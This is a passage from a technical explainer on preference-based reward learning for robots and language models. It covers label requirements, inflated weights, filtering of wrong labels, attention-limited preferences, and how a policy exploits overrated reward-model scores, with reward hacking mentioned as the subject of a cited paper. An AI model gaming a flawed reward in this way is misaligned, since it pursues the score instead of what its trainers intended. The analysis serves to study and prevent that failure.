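More labels on the same clips do not always add directions. The differences between $N$ clips span at most $N-1$ directions, so the 52,326 Reacher labels of Tien and colleagues, if they came from 324 episodes, covered at most 323 directions. *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons* (Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues, 2021) analyses comparisons that reuse items in this way. Its guarantee requires the number of comparisons to grow with $d$ and the number of different items to grow roughly in proportion to $d$. These conditions are sufficient, but smaller numbers may also work.

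Labels can also measure some directions more precisely than others. For example, a trainer might have 900 labels to estimate one unknown score for each of ten clips with nearly equal true rewards. If the trainer compares only neighbours in a chain, 100 times each, the gap between each pair of neighbours has a standard error of 0.2. The gap between the first and last clips has a standard error of 0.6, because nine independent errors add up. If the trainer instead compares all 45 pairs 20 times each, every gap has a standard error of 0.2.

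The two plans are equally accurate on their own sampled queries. Shah and colleagues also bound the error in the scores themselves, and this bound differs between the plans. It is of order $d/(\lambda_2 n)$, where $\lambda_2$ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian, a matrix that records how often each pair is compared. For the chain, $\lambda_2$ is about 20 times smaller, so the bound is larger. Preference-based training could produce a chain if each round's queries compared new clips only with those of the round before. The estimated score gap between a fall from an early round and a stride from a late one would then accumulate the errors of all the rounds between them.

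Zhu and colleagues also prove that a small error on the sampled queries does not guarantee that a policy trained on the reward model's scores will be good.

### Inflated weights

The systematic error in logistic regression disappears as labels accumulate if the number of features stays fixed, but it remains if the number of features grows in proportion to the number of labels. *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression* (Sur and Candès, 2018) derives the size of this error. The results apply directly to preference fitting, where each label is one observation.

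The paper's main example has 4,000 observations and 800 independent features, or five observations per feature. The true weights are scaled so that about 95% of the true probabilities lie between 0.011 and 0.989. The fitted weights were centred on 1.499 times the true weights, and they varied more than the textbook formula predicts. For features with a true weight of zero, the fitted weights had a standard deviation of about 4.75, while the formula gives 2.66. With ten observations per feature, the multiple falls from 1.499 to 1.168. Statistics courses often describe five or ten observations per feature as reasonably safe.

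The inflation occurs because a model with many weights can partly fit the random variation in its labels. This makes the labels look more predictable than they are, so the model learns larger weights. If the inflation factor is 1.5, a true reward gap of 1 becomes 1.5, and the predicted preference probability rises from 0.73 to 0.82. For a true gap of 2, the probability rises from 0.88 to 0.95.

Multiplying every weight by the same factor leaves the order of the clips unchanged, but the random part of the error changes it. The formulas of Sur and Candès imply that a model fitted with five labels per feature puts 18% of new pairs in the wrong order, if they come from the same distribution as the training pairs. With ten labels per feature, the figure is 12%.

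With too few labels per feature, the model can fit every label perfectly, and then no finite estimate exists, as with the single (1, 1) label. If the features have no relation to the labels, the threshold is two labels per feature. A stronger relation makes a perfect fit easier, so it raises the threshold. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) calculates the threshold exactly. In large problems, a finite estimate almost always exists above it and almost never below it. Fifty labels on Walker's 30 state and action values come to 1.7 per feature, so a linear reward model would probably fit them perfectly even if the trainer had answered at random.

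These results assume Gaussian features, which clips of a walking robot do not have, but the assumption may not matter much. Sur and Candès found the same inflation in a simulation whose features took only the values 0, 1 and 2 before rescaling, and *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the sharp boundary to a wider family of feature distributions and to other models of yes-or-no choices. The results also assume no penalty, which is a more important difference from practice. *The Impact of Regularization on High-dimensional Logistic Regression* (2019) notes that a penalty makes it possible to recover the weights even where no finite unpenalised estimate exists, which is a good reason for the weight decay in preference-based training.

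### What adds dimensions

The table shows how many labels give $d/n=0.2$ for several kinds of input, assuming the reward is linear in the listed values. The label counts ignore constants, so they are useful for comparing inputs but not for deciding how many labels to collect.

| Input to the reward model | Values | Labels for $d/n=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Walker's state | 24 | 120 |
| State and action | 30 | 150 |
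| State and action over the last ten steps | 300 | 1,500 |
| State and action, with all squares and products | 495 | 2,475 |
| One greyscale image of 84 × 84 pixels | 7,056 | 35,280 |
| Four such images | 28,224 | 141,120 |

The reward model takes both the state and the policy's outputs as input, so an extra joint increases $d$ through its torque as well as its position and speed. Including past steps multiplies $d$. A single step can't show whether Walker's legs alternate, so a reward model needs several steps as input to represent a trainer's preference for alternating legs. Unlike lengthening the segment, this adds unknowns, because each past step gets its own weights.

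Reward models often need squares and products of the state values as inputs too. A linear reward on the raw values alone cannot express that a torso angle near zero is better than a large angle in either direction. Leaving out the squares lowers the number of input dimensions $d$ and reduces the number of labels needed, but it can replace random variation with systematic error.

Fitting several scores at once also takes more labels. Separate linear scores for speed, posture and smoothness, each computed from 30 input values, have 90 weights in total. If the trainer answers a separate question for each score, 150 labels split evenly give 50 per score. If the trainer gives only an overall preference, the labels determine at most the combined reward and don't show which score was responsible for the preference.

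For language models, the features are usually the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, as Zhu and colleagues describe. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model has 4,096 of them, so the same ratio of five labels per feature gives 20,480 labels.

But the last row of the table is a reason to doubt this way of counting. Christiano's team used about 5,500 human labels per Atari game, and their reward model took a stack of four images as input, so $d/n$ was 5.1. The model was also a neural network with many more weights than inputs. Agents still learned to play several of the games.

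### Margin and connectivity

For neural networks, the general theory gives even worse scaling than the linear count. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) assumes little about the true reward except that it is smooth. The main term in its error bound shrinks as $n^{-\beta/(d+2\beta)}$, where $n$ is the number of labels, $\beta$ measures smoothness and $d$ is the number of input values. With $\beta=1$, halving this term takes 16 times as many labels for two inputs and more than four billion times as many for Walker's 30.

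Reward models learn the Walker task from about 1,000 labels. The bound covers even the most complex smooth functions of 30 variables, and the rewards people care about are evidently much simpler. Counting a network's weights is no better a guide to how many labels it needs. Kadıoğlu and colleagues cite a medical-imaging network with 5.9 million weights that learned from comparisons among 80 images, which form only 3,160 distinct pairs. The network still reached an AUC of 0.92 on test images, meaning it ranked a positive case above a negative one 92% of the time.

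Pukdee and colleagues, whose connectivity measure compares how well the labelled pairs cover the test behaviour, offer an account that applies to any class of reward model. It uses two quantities in addition to the complexity of the class: connectivity, and the *margin*, which is the true reward gap between two options. The fitted model orders a pair correctly whenever its error in the gap is smaller than the gap itself. With high probability, and for every threshold $k>0$, this gives

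$$\text{accuracy}\;\ge\;\Pr\big(|\text{true gap}|\ge k\big)-\frac{D\cdot\text{Comp}}{k^2\,\lambda_{\text{conn}}}$$

where $D$ is a constant and Comp is a measure of how easily the class of reward models can fit random labels, which falls as $n$ grows. If all the gaps double, $k$ can double as well, and the subtracted term becomes four times smaller.

For a linear model, standard theory limits the complexity by the length of the weight vector times the length of the feature differences, divided by $\sqrt n$, so the number of features does not appear explicitly. A thousand copies of one feature make the differences about 32 times longer, but the weights can then be 32 times shorter, which leaves the limit the same as for a single feature. A thousand independent features do not allow the same reduction in the weights. Redundancy among features probably explains part of the success on Atari,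 where most pixels either stay the same or change together.

The number of input dimensions can still matter through connectivity. In the linear case, $\lambda_{\text{conn}}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, so it drops to zero if the queries miss even one direction that matters at test time. Extra features do the most harm when they hardly vary across the labelled clips but do vary in later behaviour.

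Pukdee and colleagues tested the effect of margin by changing the spacing of the true scores while keeping the inputs and the network the same. Each of the 16 options was described by 128 numbers. One version used scores from a small random network, and the other kept the same order but spaced the scores evenly, with at least 0.125 between neighbours. With few labels, the network was substantially more accurate on the evenly spaced version, and the difference narrowed as labels were added. The dimension and the number of weights were identical in both versions, so they can't explain the difference.

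This seems to conflict with Zhu's bound, under which a wider range of rewards requires more labels, but the two results concern different tasks. In Zhu's bound, the factor in $C$ that depends on range is 5.1 if every reward lies between -1 and 1. If rewards can lie anywhere between -5 and 5, the factor is 150, which multiplies the number of labels needed by about 875. The size of a large gap is difficult to measure because nearly all the answers agree. Gaps of 5 and 6 give preference probabilities of 0.993 and 0.998, which take hundreds of labels to tell apart, but a few answers are enough to show which option is better. Training needs both kinds of information, since a policy that must trade one behaviour against another depends on the sizes of the gaps as well as on which option is better.

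The evidence on connectivity is more mixed. In the same simulations, the researchers varied which options appeared as the rejected one. Very easy or very hard rejected options gave low connectivity and poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy. Choosing the rejected options to maximise connectivity improved accuracy only when the margins were large.

Collecting data with larger margins can reduce coverage. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies a common way to build preference data for language models, in which a program samples $N$ answers, a judge picks the best, and the dataset pairs it with one of the others. A larger $N$ widens the margins in the learned reward, roughly in proportion to $N$. It also concentrates the comparisons on the top answers, so two mediocre answers are rarely compared, and connectivity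 can fall exponentially as $N$ grows. Large $N$ should therefore help most when labels are scarce. On prompts from UltraFeedback, 2,048 pairs with $N=16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with $N=2$. In a simulation with 131,072 pairs, $N=2$ was better than $N=8$ by up to ten percentage points, but no such reversal appeared on the real prompts.

The fourfold reduction saves human time only if a person can pick the best of 16 in less than four times the time needed to compare two. That may be realistic for pictures but is unlikely for long texts or robot clips. In the UltraFeedback experiment, an existing reward model picked the winners. The paper suggests that a person could find the best of $N$ with at most $\log_2 N$ pairwise comparisons in a knockout tournament, but $\log_2 N$ is the number of rounds. A tournament among 16 answers takes 15 comparisons, so picking 2,048 winners would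 take 30,720 comparisons, far more than the 8,192 they replace.

It would also do little for a robot's first round of queries, because margin and connectivity are both low at that stage and even the best of 16 attempts is a fall.

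## Wrong labels in a small dataset

The Bradley–Terry model allows for wrong choices between clips with similar rewards. But a slip, such as pressing the wrong key, can happen on any query, even when the robot walks in one clip and lies on the floor in the other.

The Bradley–Terry loss gives too much weight to wrong answers on easy queries. If the model has already learned the correct reward gap of 5, a correct answer widens the gap with a gradient of 0.007 and a wrong answer narrows it with a gradient of 0.993, so one wrong answer offsets 148 correct ones. Christiano and colleagues assume that one answer in ten is random, which lowers this ratio to 17.

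Slips also reduce the information in the dataset. If a trainer reverses a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers at random, each label carries at most

$$1+\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

bits. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ this is 0.53, so 50 labels carry at most about 27 bits. The limit falls to 0.28 bits per label at 20% errors, 0.12 at 30% and 0.03 at 40%. Repeating queries is an expensive remedy. If the trainer answers the same query three times and the program takes the majority, the error rate drops from 10% to 2.8%, but the majority answer carries at most 0.82 bits. Three different queries could have provided 1.59.

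### What scripted mistakes cost

In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues measured the effect of imperfect answers on four tasks: Walker, the four-legged Quadruped, and two Meta-world robot-arm tasks, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole. They compared an error-free scripted teacher with their five flawed ones. The mistaken teacher reverses one answer in ten, the random teacher chooses according to Bradley–Terry probabilities, and the other three are short-sighted, undecided and skipping. The undecided teacher declares a tie if the two segments' total rewards differ by less than a tenth of what the current policy earns in an average segment, and the skipping teacher discards the query if both totals are below that amount.

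PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method both did fairly well when trained with teachers that declared ties or skipped queries, but often did badly with the mistaken and random teachers. On Quadruped, ties and skips gave better results than error-free answers to every query. This is probably because an error-free teacher picks a winner even when two clips have nearly equal total rewards, which pushes the model to learn a large gap where the true one is tiny.

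*B-Pref* presents its results on wrong labels as graphs, but *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts the drop in PEBBLE's performance on that benchmark at 20% when 10% of labels are wrong. Other measurements suggest that the drop depends heavily on the task. In *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), PEBBLE's true return on Walker was 877 with error-free labels and 749 with 10% errors, a drop of 15%. On Quadruped it fell from 620 to 292, a drop of 53%. The paper does not specify the label budget for the error-free runs, so part of these differences may have another cause. When Xie and colleagues trained a reward model with PEBBLE's method, 10% errors reduced performance by 5% on Walker and by 29% on a task where a cart swings up a pole.

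Short-sightedness did less harm. It cost PEBBLE 13% on Walker and nothing on Quadruped, according to Cheng and colleagues.

### Filtering labels with the reward model

RIME adds a filter for wrong labels to PEBBLE. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise wrong labels, so a label that the reward model fits poorly is more likely to be wrong. RIME screens all the labels collected so far each time it refits the reward model.

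1. It calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each label and the model's prediction. For a decisive label, this equals the label's cross-entropy loss.
2. It keeps labels whose divergence is below a lower threshold.
3. It reverses labels whose divergence is above an upper threshold of 6.9, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 0.1%.
4. It leaves out the labels in between, though they can return at a later refit.

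The lower threshold comes from a short argument. If the loss on every correct label is at most $\rho$, the model gives each correct answer a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$. The wrong answer to the same query then has a probability of at most $1-e^{-\rho}$, so its divergence is at least $-\ln(1-e^{-\rho})$, or roughly $-\ln\rho+\rho/2$. The program takes $\rho$ to be the largest loss among the labels it used in the previous update, and sets

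$$\tau_{\text{lower}}=-\ln\rho+\alpha\rho+b_t s$$

where $\alpha$ is 0.5, $s$ is the standard deviation of the divergences and $b_t$ is a weight that falls from 3 to 1. The last term makes the filter lenient at first, because unfamiliar behaviour can produce a large loss even when the label is correct.

The warm start takes place before the first query. Like PEBBLE, RIME rewards the robot for reaching unfamiliar states, but it also trains the reward model to predict that novelty reward, rescaled to between −1 and 1. When the labels arrive, PEBBLE keeps only the policy and resets the network that estimates future reward, whereas RIME keeps the policy, that network and the reward model. Keeping all three reduces the drop in performance when training switches to the learned reward.

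The table shows true returns on Walker, averaged over five runs, where the maximum is 1,000. The standard deviations the paper reports range from 80 to 252. The third column is the number of labels multiplied by the information limit above.

| Labels | Wrong | Information limit (bits) | PEBBLE | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10% | 266 | 749 | 909 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 278 | 656 | 894 |
| 500 | 20% | 139 | 490 | 806 |
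| 1,000 | 30% | 119 | 431 | 741 |
| 500 | 30% | 59 | 230 | 493 |
| 10,000 | 40% | 290 | – | 555 |

When up to 30% of the labels are wrong, the returns of both algorithms roughly follow the amount of information in the labels, and RIME achieves higher returns from the same amount of information. In the last row, 10,000 labels with 40% errors could carry slightly more information than 500 labels with 10% errors, but RIME's return is much lower with the 10,000 labels, so the filter itself probably fails at that error rate.

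RIME's advantage over PEBBLE also varies between tasks. On the button task with 10,000 labels and 20% errors, RIME succeeded in 92% of attempts and PEBBLE in 22%. On Cheetah, a running robot, their returns averaged over five error rates were nearly equal, at 602 and 605. On a hammering task with 20,000 labels and 30% errors, RIME succeeded in 2% of attempts and PEBBLE in 16%. A simpler filter drops up to 30% of the labels in order of loss. It did nearly as well as RIME on the button task with 20,000 labels and 30% errors (74% against 80%), but worse on Walker (572 against 741).

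### The circularity of the filter

The model that screens the labels has learned from those same labels, so if it is wrong early on, it can reject the answers that would correct it. In the two-feature example, the model fitted to a single label gave the knee-lifting clip a 0.89 probability of being preferred to the walking clip. If the trainer now correctly prefers walking, that label has a divergence of 2.2. This is above the lower threshold, which converged to 0.97 on Walker, so the filter would exclude the label. The model that started from weights (−1, 1) put knee-lifting almost 7 points ahead after 100 steps, just enough for the filter to reverse the correct answer.

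On the button task, the threshold converged to 0.71, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 0.49. By then, the filter was excluding almost every label that contradicted the model.

The warm start is supposed to give the filter a better model to begin with. Cheng and colleagues tested the two components separately:

| Components | Walker, 10% wrong | Walker, 30% wrong | Button, 10% wrong | Button, 30% wrong |
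|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (PEBBLE) | 749 | 431 | 93% | 22% |
| Warm start only | 821 | 483 | 93% | 26% |
| Filter only | 688 | 457 | 97% | 65% |
| Both | 909 | 741 | 100% | 80% |

On Walker, where labels are few, the filter alone did slightly worse than no filter when 10% of the labels were wrong, and hardly better when 30% were. With the warm start, it added 88 points at 10% and 258 at 30%. On the button task, which has 10,000 or 20,000 labels, the filter helped even without a warm start. These results are consistent with the filter needing a better model than a small dataset can provide.

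But the warm start only partly solves the circularity. The novelty reward contains no information about what the trainer wants, so a model trained on it can detect a wrong label only by luck. On Walker, for example, unfamiliar states may happen to include upright and moving ones. The warm start also raised returns when there was no filter, so some of its benefit comes from a smoother start to policy training. The experiment measured only returns, and counting the wrong labels the filter caught would have been a more direct test.

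Leniency early in training seems to matter at least as much. On Walker with 30% of labels wrong, the changing lower threshold gave a return of 741. Constant thresholds of 0.9 and 1.1, on either side of its final value, gave 256 and 468, and 468 was the best result for any constant threshold. A filter that starts out strict probably preserves the early model's mistakes.

### Cutting the hypothesis space conservatively

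Xie and colleagues use hypothesis space batch cutting to avoid deciding which labels are wrong. They start with every reward function the model could represent and use the labels to rule some out. If each label rules out every function that ranks its two clips in the opposite order, one wrong label permanently rules out the true reward function.

One remedy is to collect labels in batches of $N$ and keep every reward function that agrees with at least $\lfloor(1-\gamma)N\rfloor$ labels in each batch, where $\gamma$ is the largest share of wrong labels expected in a batch. If the actual share is no higher than $\gamma$, the true reward function agrees with enough labels to be kept.

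In the two-feature model, suppose the trainer correctly prefers the clips with differences (1, 1) and (1, −1), then mistakenly prefers (−2, −1). Only the weights (0, 0) are consistent with all three answers. If one wrong answer in three is allowed, the true weights (1, 0) remain possible because they agree with two answers. The weights (0, −1), which reward the robot only for keeping its knees low, also agree with two answers, so more labels are needed to rule them out.

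Allowing for wrong labels slows learning, because each batch of labels rules out fewer bad reward functions. A reward function that orders clips at random has a 0.1% chance of passing a batch of ten labels if it must agree with all of them, 5.5% if it can disagree with up to two (a 20% allowance), and 17% if it can disagree with up to three (a 30% allowance).

With 30% of the labels wrong, batch cutting scored much higher than PEBBLE's reward learning on both tasks. On Walker, a controller that planned with the true reward scored 473. Batch cutting scored 459 with error-free labels and 417 with 30% errors, while PEBBLE's reward learning fell from 444 to 277. On the pole task, the same error rate lowered the score from 138 to 111 with batch cutting and from 143 to 43 with PEBBLE's reward learning. These scores are not comparable with RIME's, because a planner controlled the robot instead of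 a trained policy.

The main tests set the allowance for wrong labels to the true error rate, which is unknown when people provide the labels. On Walker with 20% errors, Xie and colleagues found that an allowance of 30% worked about as well as 20%, and that no allowance worked much worse. The guarantee also requires errors to stay within the allowance in every batch. If a trainer errs independently on 20% of queries, 32% of batches of ten contain more than two errors. The probability of keeping the true reward through ten batches would then be 2% with an allowance of 20%, or 28% with an allowance of 30%.

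The theory uses the whole surviving set, but a neural network has too many weights for the program to track all of it. The program instead searches for 16 networks that satisfy the rule and averages their scores.

### Mistakes that depend on the clips

The tests so far reversed labels without regard to what the clips showed. People's mistakes probably do depend on the clips, as an experiment with RIME suggests. Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no background in robotics to teach the one-legged Hopper a backflip, using 100 labels each. Nearly 40% of their answers contradicted a hand-written backflip reward. If these had been random reversals, the 100 labels would have carried about 3 bits, enough to choose among eight behaviours. Yet Hopper learned to do consecutive backflips. Many of the contradictions must have been on pairs of clips that were close in quality, or on pairs where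 the students' idea of a good backflip differed from the scripted one.

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) simulates teachers whose error rate depends on the pair of clips they compare. One errs more often when the clips are similar. Another errs according to how much the clips differ in joint torque, because violent movements can look unstable and be hard to judge. A third reverses the labels on the pairs whose predicted total rewards are closest. The experiments used error rates from 10% to 40% on walking and running robots and on robot arms, with five runs per setting.

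RIME did significantly worse with some of these teachers than with random errors, and algorithms without a filter beat it in most settings. On Walker, however, RIME did better with the torque-related errors than with random ones.

RIME's threshold probably explains its failures. With a lower threshold of 0.97, the filter keeps any wrong label on a pair with a predicted gap below 0.5. If the mistakes are mostly on close pairs, the filter keeps most of them while still removing surprising labels that may be correct. An unfiltered Bradley–Terry fit already allows for frequent errors near a tie, so these mistakes should harm it less.

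However, some of the simulated teachers mislabel clips more often than a confused person would. When two clips are nearly identical, the similarity teacher reverses the label almost every time, whereas a person who saw no difference would guess and be right half the time. Li and colleagues also used language models as teachers and found that the models' errors resembled the feature-dependent kind.

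### Weak preferences and limited attention

A person's answers can also be close to evenly split when one option is much better. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, separates queries that are hard because the options are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is difficult to notice. In a football clip, for example, everything may depend on a ball that is barely visible. The model is

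$$\log\frac{P(\text{first preferred})}{P(\text{second preferred})}=\eta+\beta\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the reward gap that the person would find after careful thought, $\beta$ measures how much attention the query gets, and $\eta$ is a default tendency, such as favouring the longer answer. With $\eta=0$, a gap of 5 at an attention of 0.04 produces the same 55% preference as a gap of 0.2 at full attention. A Bradley–Terry fit learns a gap of 0.2 in both cases.

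Lower attention increases the number of labels needed, even when the level of attention is known. Xing's lower bound is 4 labels at an attention of 1 and 325 at an attention of 0.1 for identifying the better of two options that differ by 1, with at most a 5% chance of error. The bound grows with $1/\beta^2$, where $\beta$ is the attention.

If people give every query the same attention, the fitted rewards shrink but keep their order. Unequal attention can change the order. Suppose three answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. B and C are written in the same style, so people easily see that B is better and choose it 88% of the time. A is written in another style, which makes it harder to compare, so people choose it only 60% of the time against either B or C. Most people choose the better answer in every pair, but a Bradley–Terry model fitted to unlimited labels still ranks B above A, because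 B beats C by a much larger margin than A beats either of them.

Xing proves that if defaults and attention can take any values, the same answers are consistent with any set of rewards. In that case, neither more labels nor a larger reward model can identify the true rewards.

Real data show a weak pattern of this sort. In the example, the log odds of A over B and B over C add up to six times the log odds of A over C, whereas the two would be equal if each answer had a single score. Xing looked for such inconsistencies in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models. The inconsistencies accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log odds, compared with the 2.5% expected from chance (p = 0.008). The votes combine many people and many prompts, which can produce the same inconsistencies even when voters pay attention.

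Response times might help distinguish pairs that are hard to judge because the difference is small from pairs with a large difference that is easy to miss. In a separate dataset, 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average for ties and 1.4 seconds for the largest differences, so response times gave some information about the size of the difference that a single choice did not. But the experiment included only the first kind of difficulty, and a person who overlooks a large difference may answer just as quickly as one who sees it at once.

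## How wrong scores misdirect exploration

Unlike a photo classifier's mistakes, a reward model's mistakes affect what it has to score next, because the policy moves towards whatever scores high. In the online loop, the clips for later queries also come from the policy's behaviour, so an error in an early reward model influences which labels the trainer will give.

### One error around the loop

The two-feature model fitted to a single label ranked knee-lifting above walking. If Walker trains on that model's scores under the *B-Pref* schedule, the error could spread as follows.

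1. The policy trains for 20,000 steps and learns to stand on one leg with the other knee raised.
2. The program stores these twenty episodes. Because PEBBLE rescores old experience, every earlier moment in which a knee happened to rise now counts as a success.
3. The program draws the next queries from the stored behaviour, which consists of early flailing and recent knee-lifting.
4. The trainer compares a one-legged stance with a fall and prefers the stance, which raises the score of knee-lifting further.

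The trainer's answer in the last step is correct, because an upright torso is part of the walking task. But the stored experience contains no strides, so the trainer can't use any query to indicate that a stride would be even better.

*From Approximation to Emergence* defines the *reward-model generalization gap* as the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on the behaviour that people labelled and how well it predicts them on the behaviour of the policy trained on its scores. For language models, the gap can appear when the policy starts producing answers with lengths, formats or styles that were rare among the labelled answers.

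### Behaviour that scores too low

Scores that are too low cause a different problem. Suppose a stride is worth 1 and standing still is worth 0. If the model scores the stride 1 and standing still 1.5, the robot stands still, and the trainer sees the overrated behaviour. If the model scores them −0.5 and 0, the robot also stands still, but the only wrong score is the one for the stride, which never appears in a clip.

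Policies vary their actions at random, so they sometimes try actions the model scores low. This can find small changes in behavior, but a stride takes many coordinated actions. If a stride needed roughly the right torques for 20 time steps in a row, and random variation produced them half the time at each step, about one attempt in a million would succeed. With 20,000 time steps per round, the robot would have about a 2% chance of producing a stride before the next queries.

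*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes such a case in a small grid world with tomatoes. The method corrects a flawed reward function using preferences between the behaviour of a reference policy and that of a policy trained on the current reward. The reference policy visits only some of the tomatoes, but its behaviour is usually preferred early in training. The standard preference loss therefore keeps raising the scores of the reference policy's steps. The trained policy then overvalues those steps and does not explore other actions that might be better.

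The paper's remedy is to correct the reward mostly by lowering scores. When the reward function ranks a pair of behaviours differently from the trainer, extra terms in the loss favour lowering the loser's score over raising the winner's. Untried actions then keep fairly high scores, so the policy still has an incentive to try them. This relies on the original reward function being optimistic about those actions, which a randomly initialised reward model is not guaranteed to be.

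### The largest of many errors

A policy that picks the highest-scoring action tends to pick one whose score is too high, and this tendency grows with the number of actions available. Suppose the scores of $N$ actions have normally distributed errors $\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_N$ with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $M$ be the largest error. For any $\lambda>0$,

$$e^{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda M}\right]\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^N\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda\epsilon_i}\right]\;=\;N e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2}$$

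The first inequality is Jensen's, and the second holds because the largest of several positive numbers is at most their sum. Taking logarithms gives $\mathbb{E}[M]\le \ln N/\lambda+\lambda\sigma^2/2$. The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda=\sqrt{2\ln N}/\sigma$, where it becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[M]\le\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

The number of actions grows exponentially with the number of outputs. If each of $m$ joint torques can take ten values, there are $10^m$ actions, and the bound is $\sigma\sqrt{2m\ln 10}$. Walker has six torques, so $m = 6$. The table compares the bound with the expected largest error in two cases.

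| Torques | Actions | Bound | Independent errors | Error linear in the torques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.1σ | 1.5σ | 0.8σ |
| 2 | 100 | 3.0σ | 2.5σ | 1.1σ |
| 6 | 1 million | 5.3σ | 4.9σ | 2.0σ |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 9.6σ | 9.3σ | 3.6σ |

The bound is loose for small $N$ but close to the true value for large $N$ if the errors are independent. In a real reward model they are correlated, because similar actions get similar scores, so the largest error grows more slowly. The last column assumes that the model's error is a weighted sum of the torques, with independent errors in the weights. Here σ is the standard deviation of that sum when every torque is at its limit. The largest error for 20 torques is then 3.6σ, compared with 9.3σ if the errors of different actions were independent. It still grows with the square root of the number of torques, because the policy can push each torque in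 whichever direction the model overrates. An error shared equally by all actions does not affect the choice of action.

Having many actions to choose from is not necessarily harmful. If the true rewards and the errors are independent and normal with the same standard deviation σ, the highest-scoring of a million actions scores about 6.9σ above average. On average, half of that is error and half is true reward, so the policy does worse than its score suggests but far better than it would by choosing at random.

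The outcome is worse if the errors are concentrated among actions that are mostly bad, which is probably typical of a walking robot early in training. Suppose the labels have established that one action is worth 3σ, with no error, while all the other actions are worth 0 and their scores have independent errors of spread σ. The chance that at least one of them outscores the good one rises from 1.3% with ten other actions to 13% with 100, 74% with 1,000, and practically 100% with a million, even though the reward model is equally accurate about each action in all four cases.

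### A failure that more labels do not cure

Even with only four actions, the best-scoring one can remain a poor choice however many labels the trainer gives. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, whose estimation bound limits the average error on the sampled queries, construct an example with a linear reward. Leaving out a third feature that is zero for every action, the true weights are (−1, 0.1), and the actions are:

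| Action | Features | True reward | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 | $\hat\theta_1+\hat\theta_2$ |
| B | (1, 0) | −1 | $\hat\theta_1$ |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 | $\hat\theta_2$ |

The dataset compares A with B $n-1$ times and B with C once. The comparisons of A with B determine the second weight, and the first weight depends on the single comparison of B with C. C is better than B by 1, so under the Bradley–Terry model the trainer prefers B with probability 0.27. If the trainer does prefer B, the fitted first weight is positive, so A outscores D and B outscores C, both by this weight. The policy therefore chooses A or B and gets at least 1 less than D would have given.

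The expected loss is about 0.27 for large $n$. The theorem's bound, at least 0.1 for every $n$ above 1, is lower because the proof uses looser estimates. Weight decay would not prevent the failure, because it shrinks the first weight without changing its sign. The best action, D, appears in no query, yet for large $n$ the model scores it almost correctly. D loses because the model overrates A and B.

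The example depends on the trainer comparing B with C only once while the rest of the dataset grows. With eleven comparisons, the chance of a majority for B would drop from 27% to 5%, and with more it would approach zero. The estimation bound does not rule out the failure because a single query has little weight in an average over $n$ queries. A pessimistic fit, which scores each action by a low estimate, avoids the failure in this example.

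Robot training can produce similar datasets. If most of the first few hundred labels compare one fall with another, the model's ranking of falling against standing depends on only a few labels.

*Sail into the Headwind* (2024) finds the same weakness in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. In the paper's example, the data cover a good answer well and a bad answer poorly, and training can raise the probability of the bad answer because of an unreliable label. DPO is designed to keep the trained model close to the original, but the paper proves that this closeness is not enough to prevent the failure.

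Robots usually lack even this protection. *REBEL* (2023) points out that a pretrained language model gives training a stable policy to stay close to, and that robot control has no equivalent.

### From one step to a whole episode

A policy collects rewards over many steps, so errors in the scores of single steps add up. Reinforcement learning algorithms usually discount future rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step. If the reward model is off by at most $\delta$ on every step the policy takes, its estimate of the policy's total discounted reward, or *value*, is off by at most

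$$\delta+\gamma\delta+\gamma^2\delta+\dots=\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.05$, the error is at most 5. If the true reward per step is between 0 and 1, the highest possible value is 100, so the error is at most 5% of the maximum. This is the same percentage as for a single step, because the factor of 100 multiplies the rewards as well as the errors.

However, $\delta$ has to hold on the policy's own behaviour, and the labels may cover quite different behaviour. Labels constrain only the total score of a clip. Suppose the reward model overrates one pose by 1, and the pose appears in a single step of a labelled 50-step clip. The clip's total is then too high by 1, which moves a predicted preference from 0.50 to 0.73. A few dozen labels may not reveal such an error. But a policy that learns to hold the pose collects the extra 1 at every step, so its estimated value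 is too high by 100.

The error in the final policy has two parts. Let $J$ be the value under the true reward, $\hat J$ the value under the reward model, $\pi^*$ the best policy and $\hat\pi$ the policy that maximises $\hat J$. Then

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\big[J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big]$$

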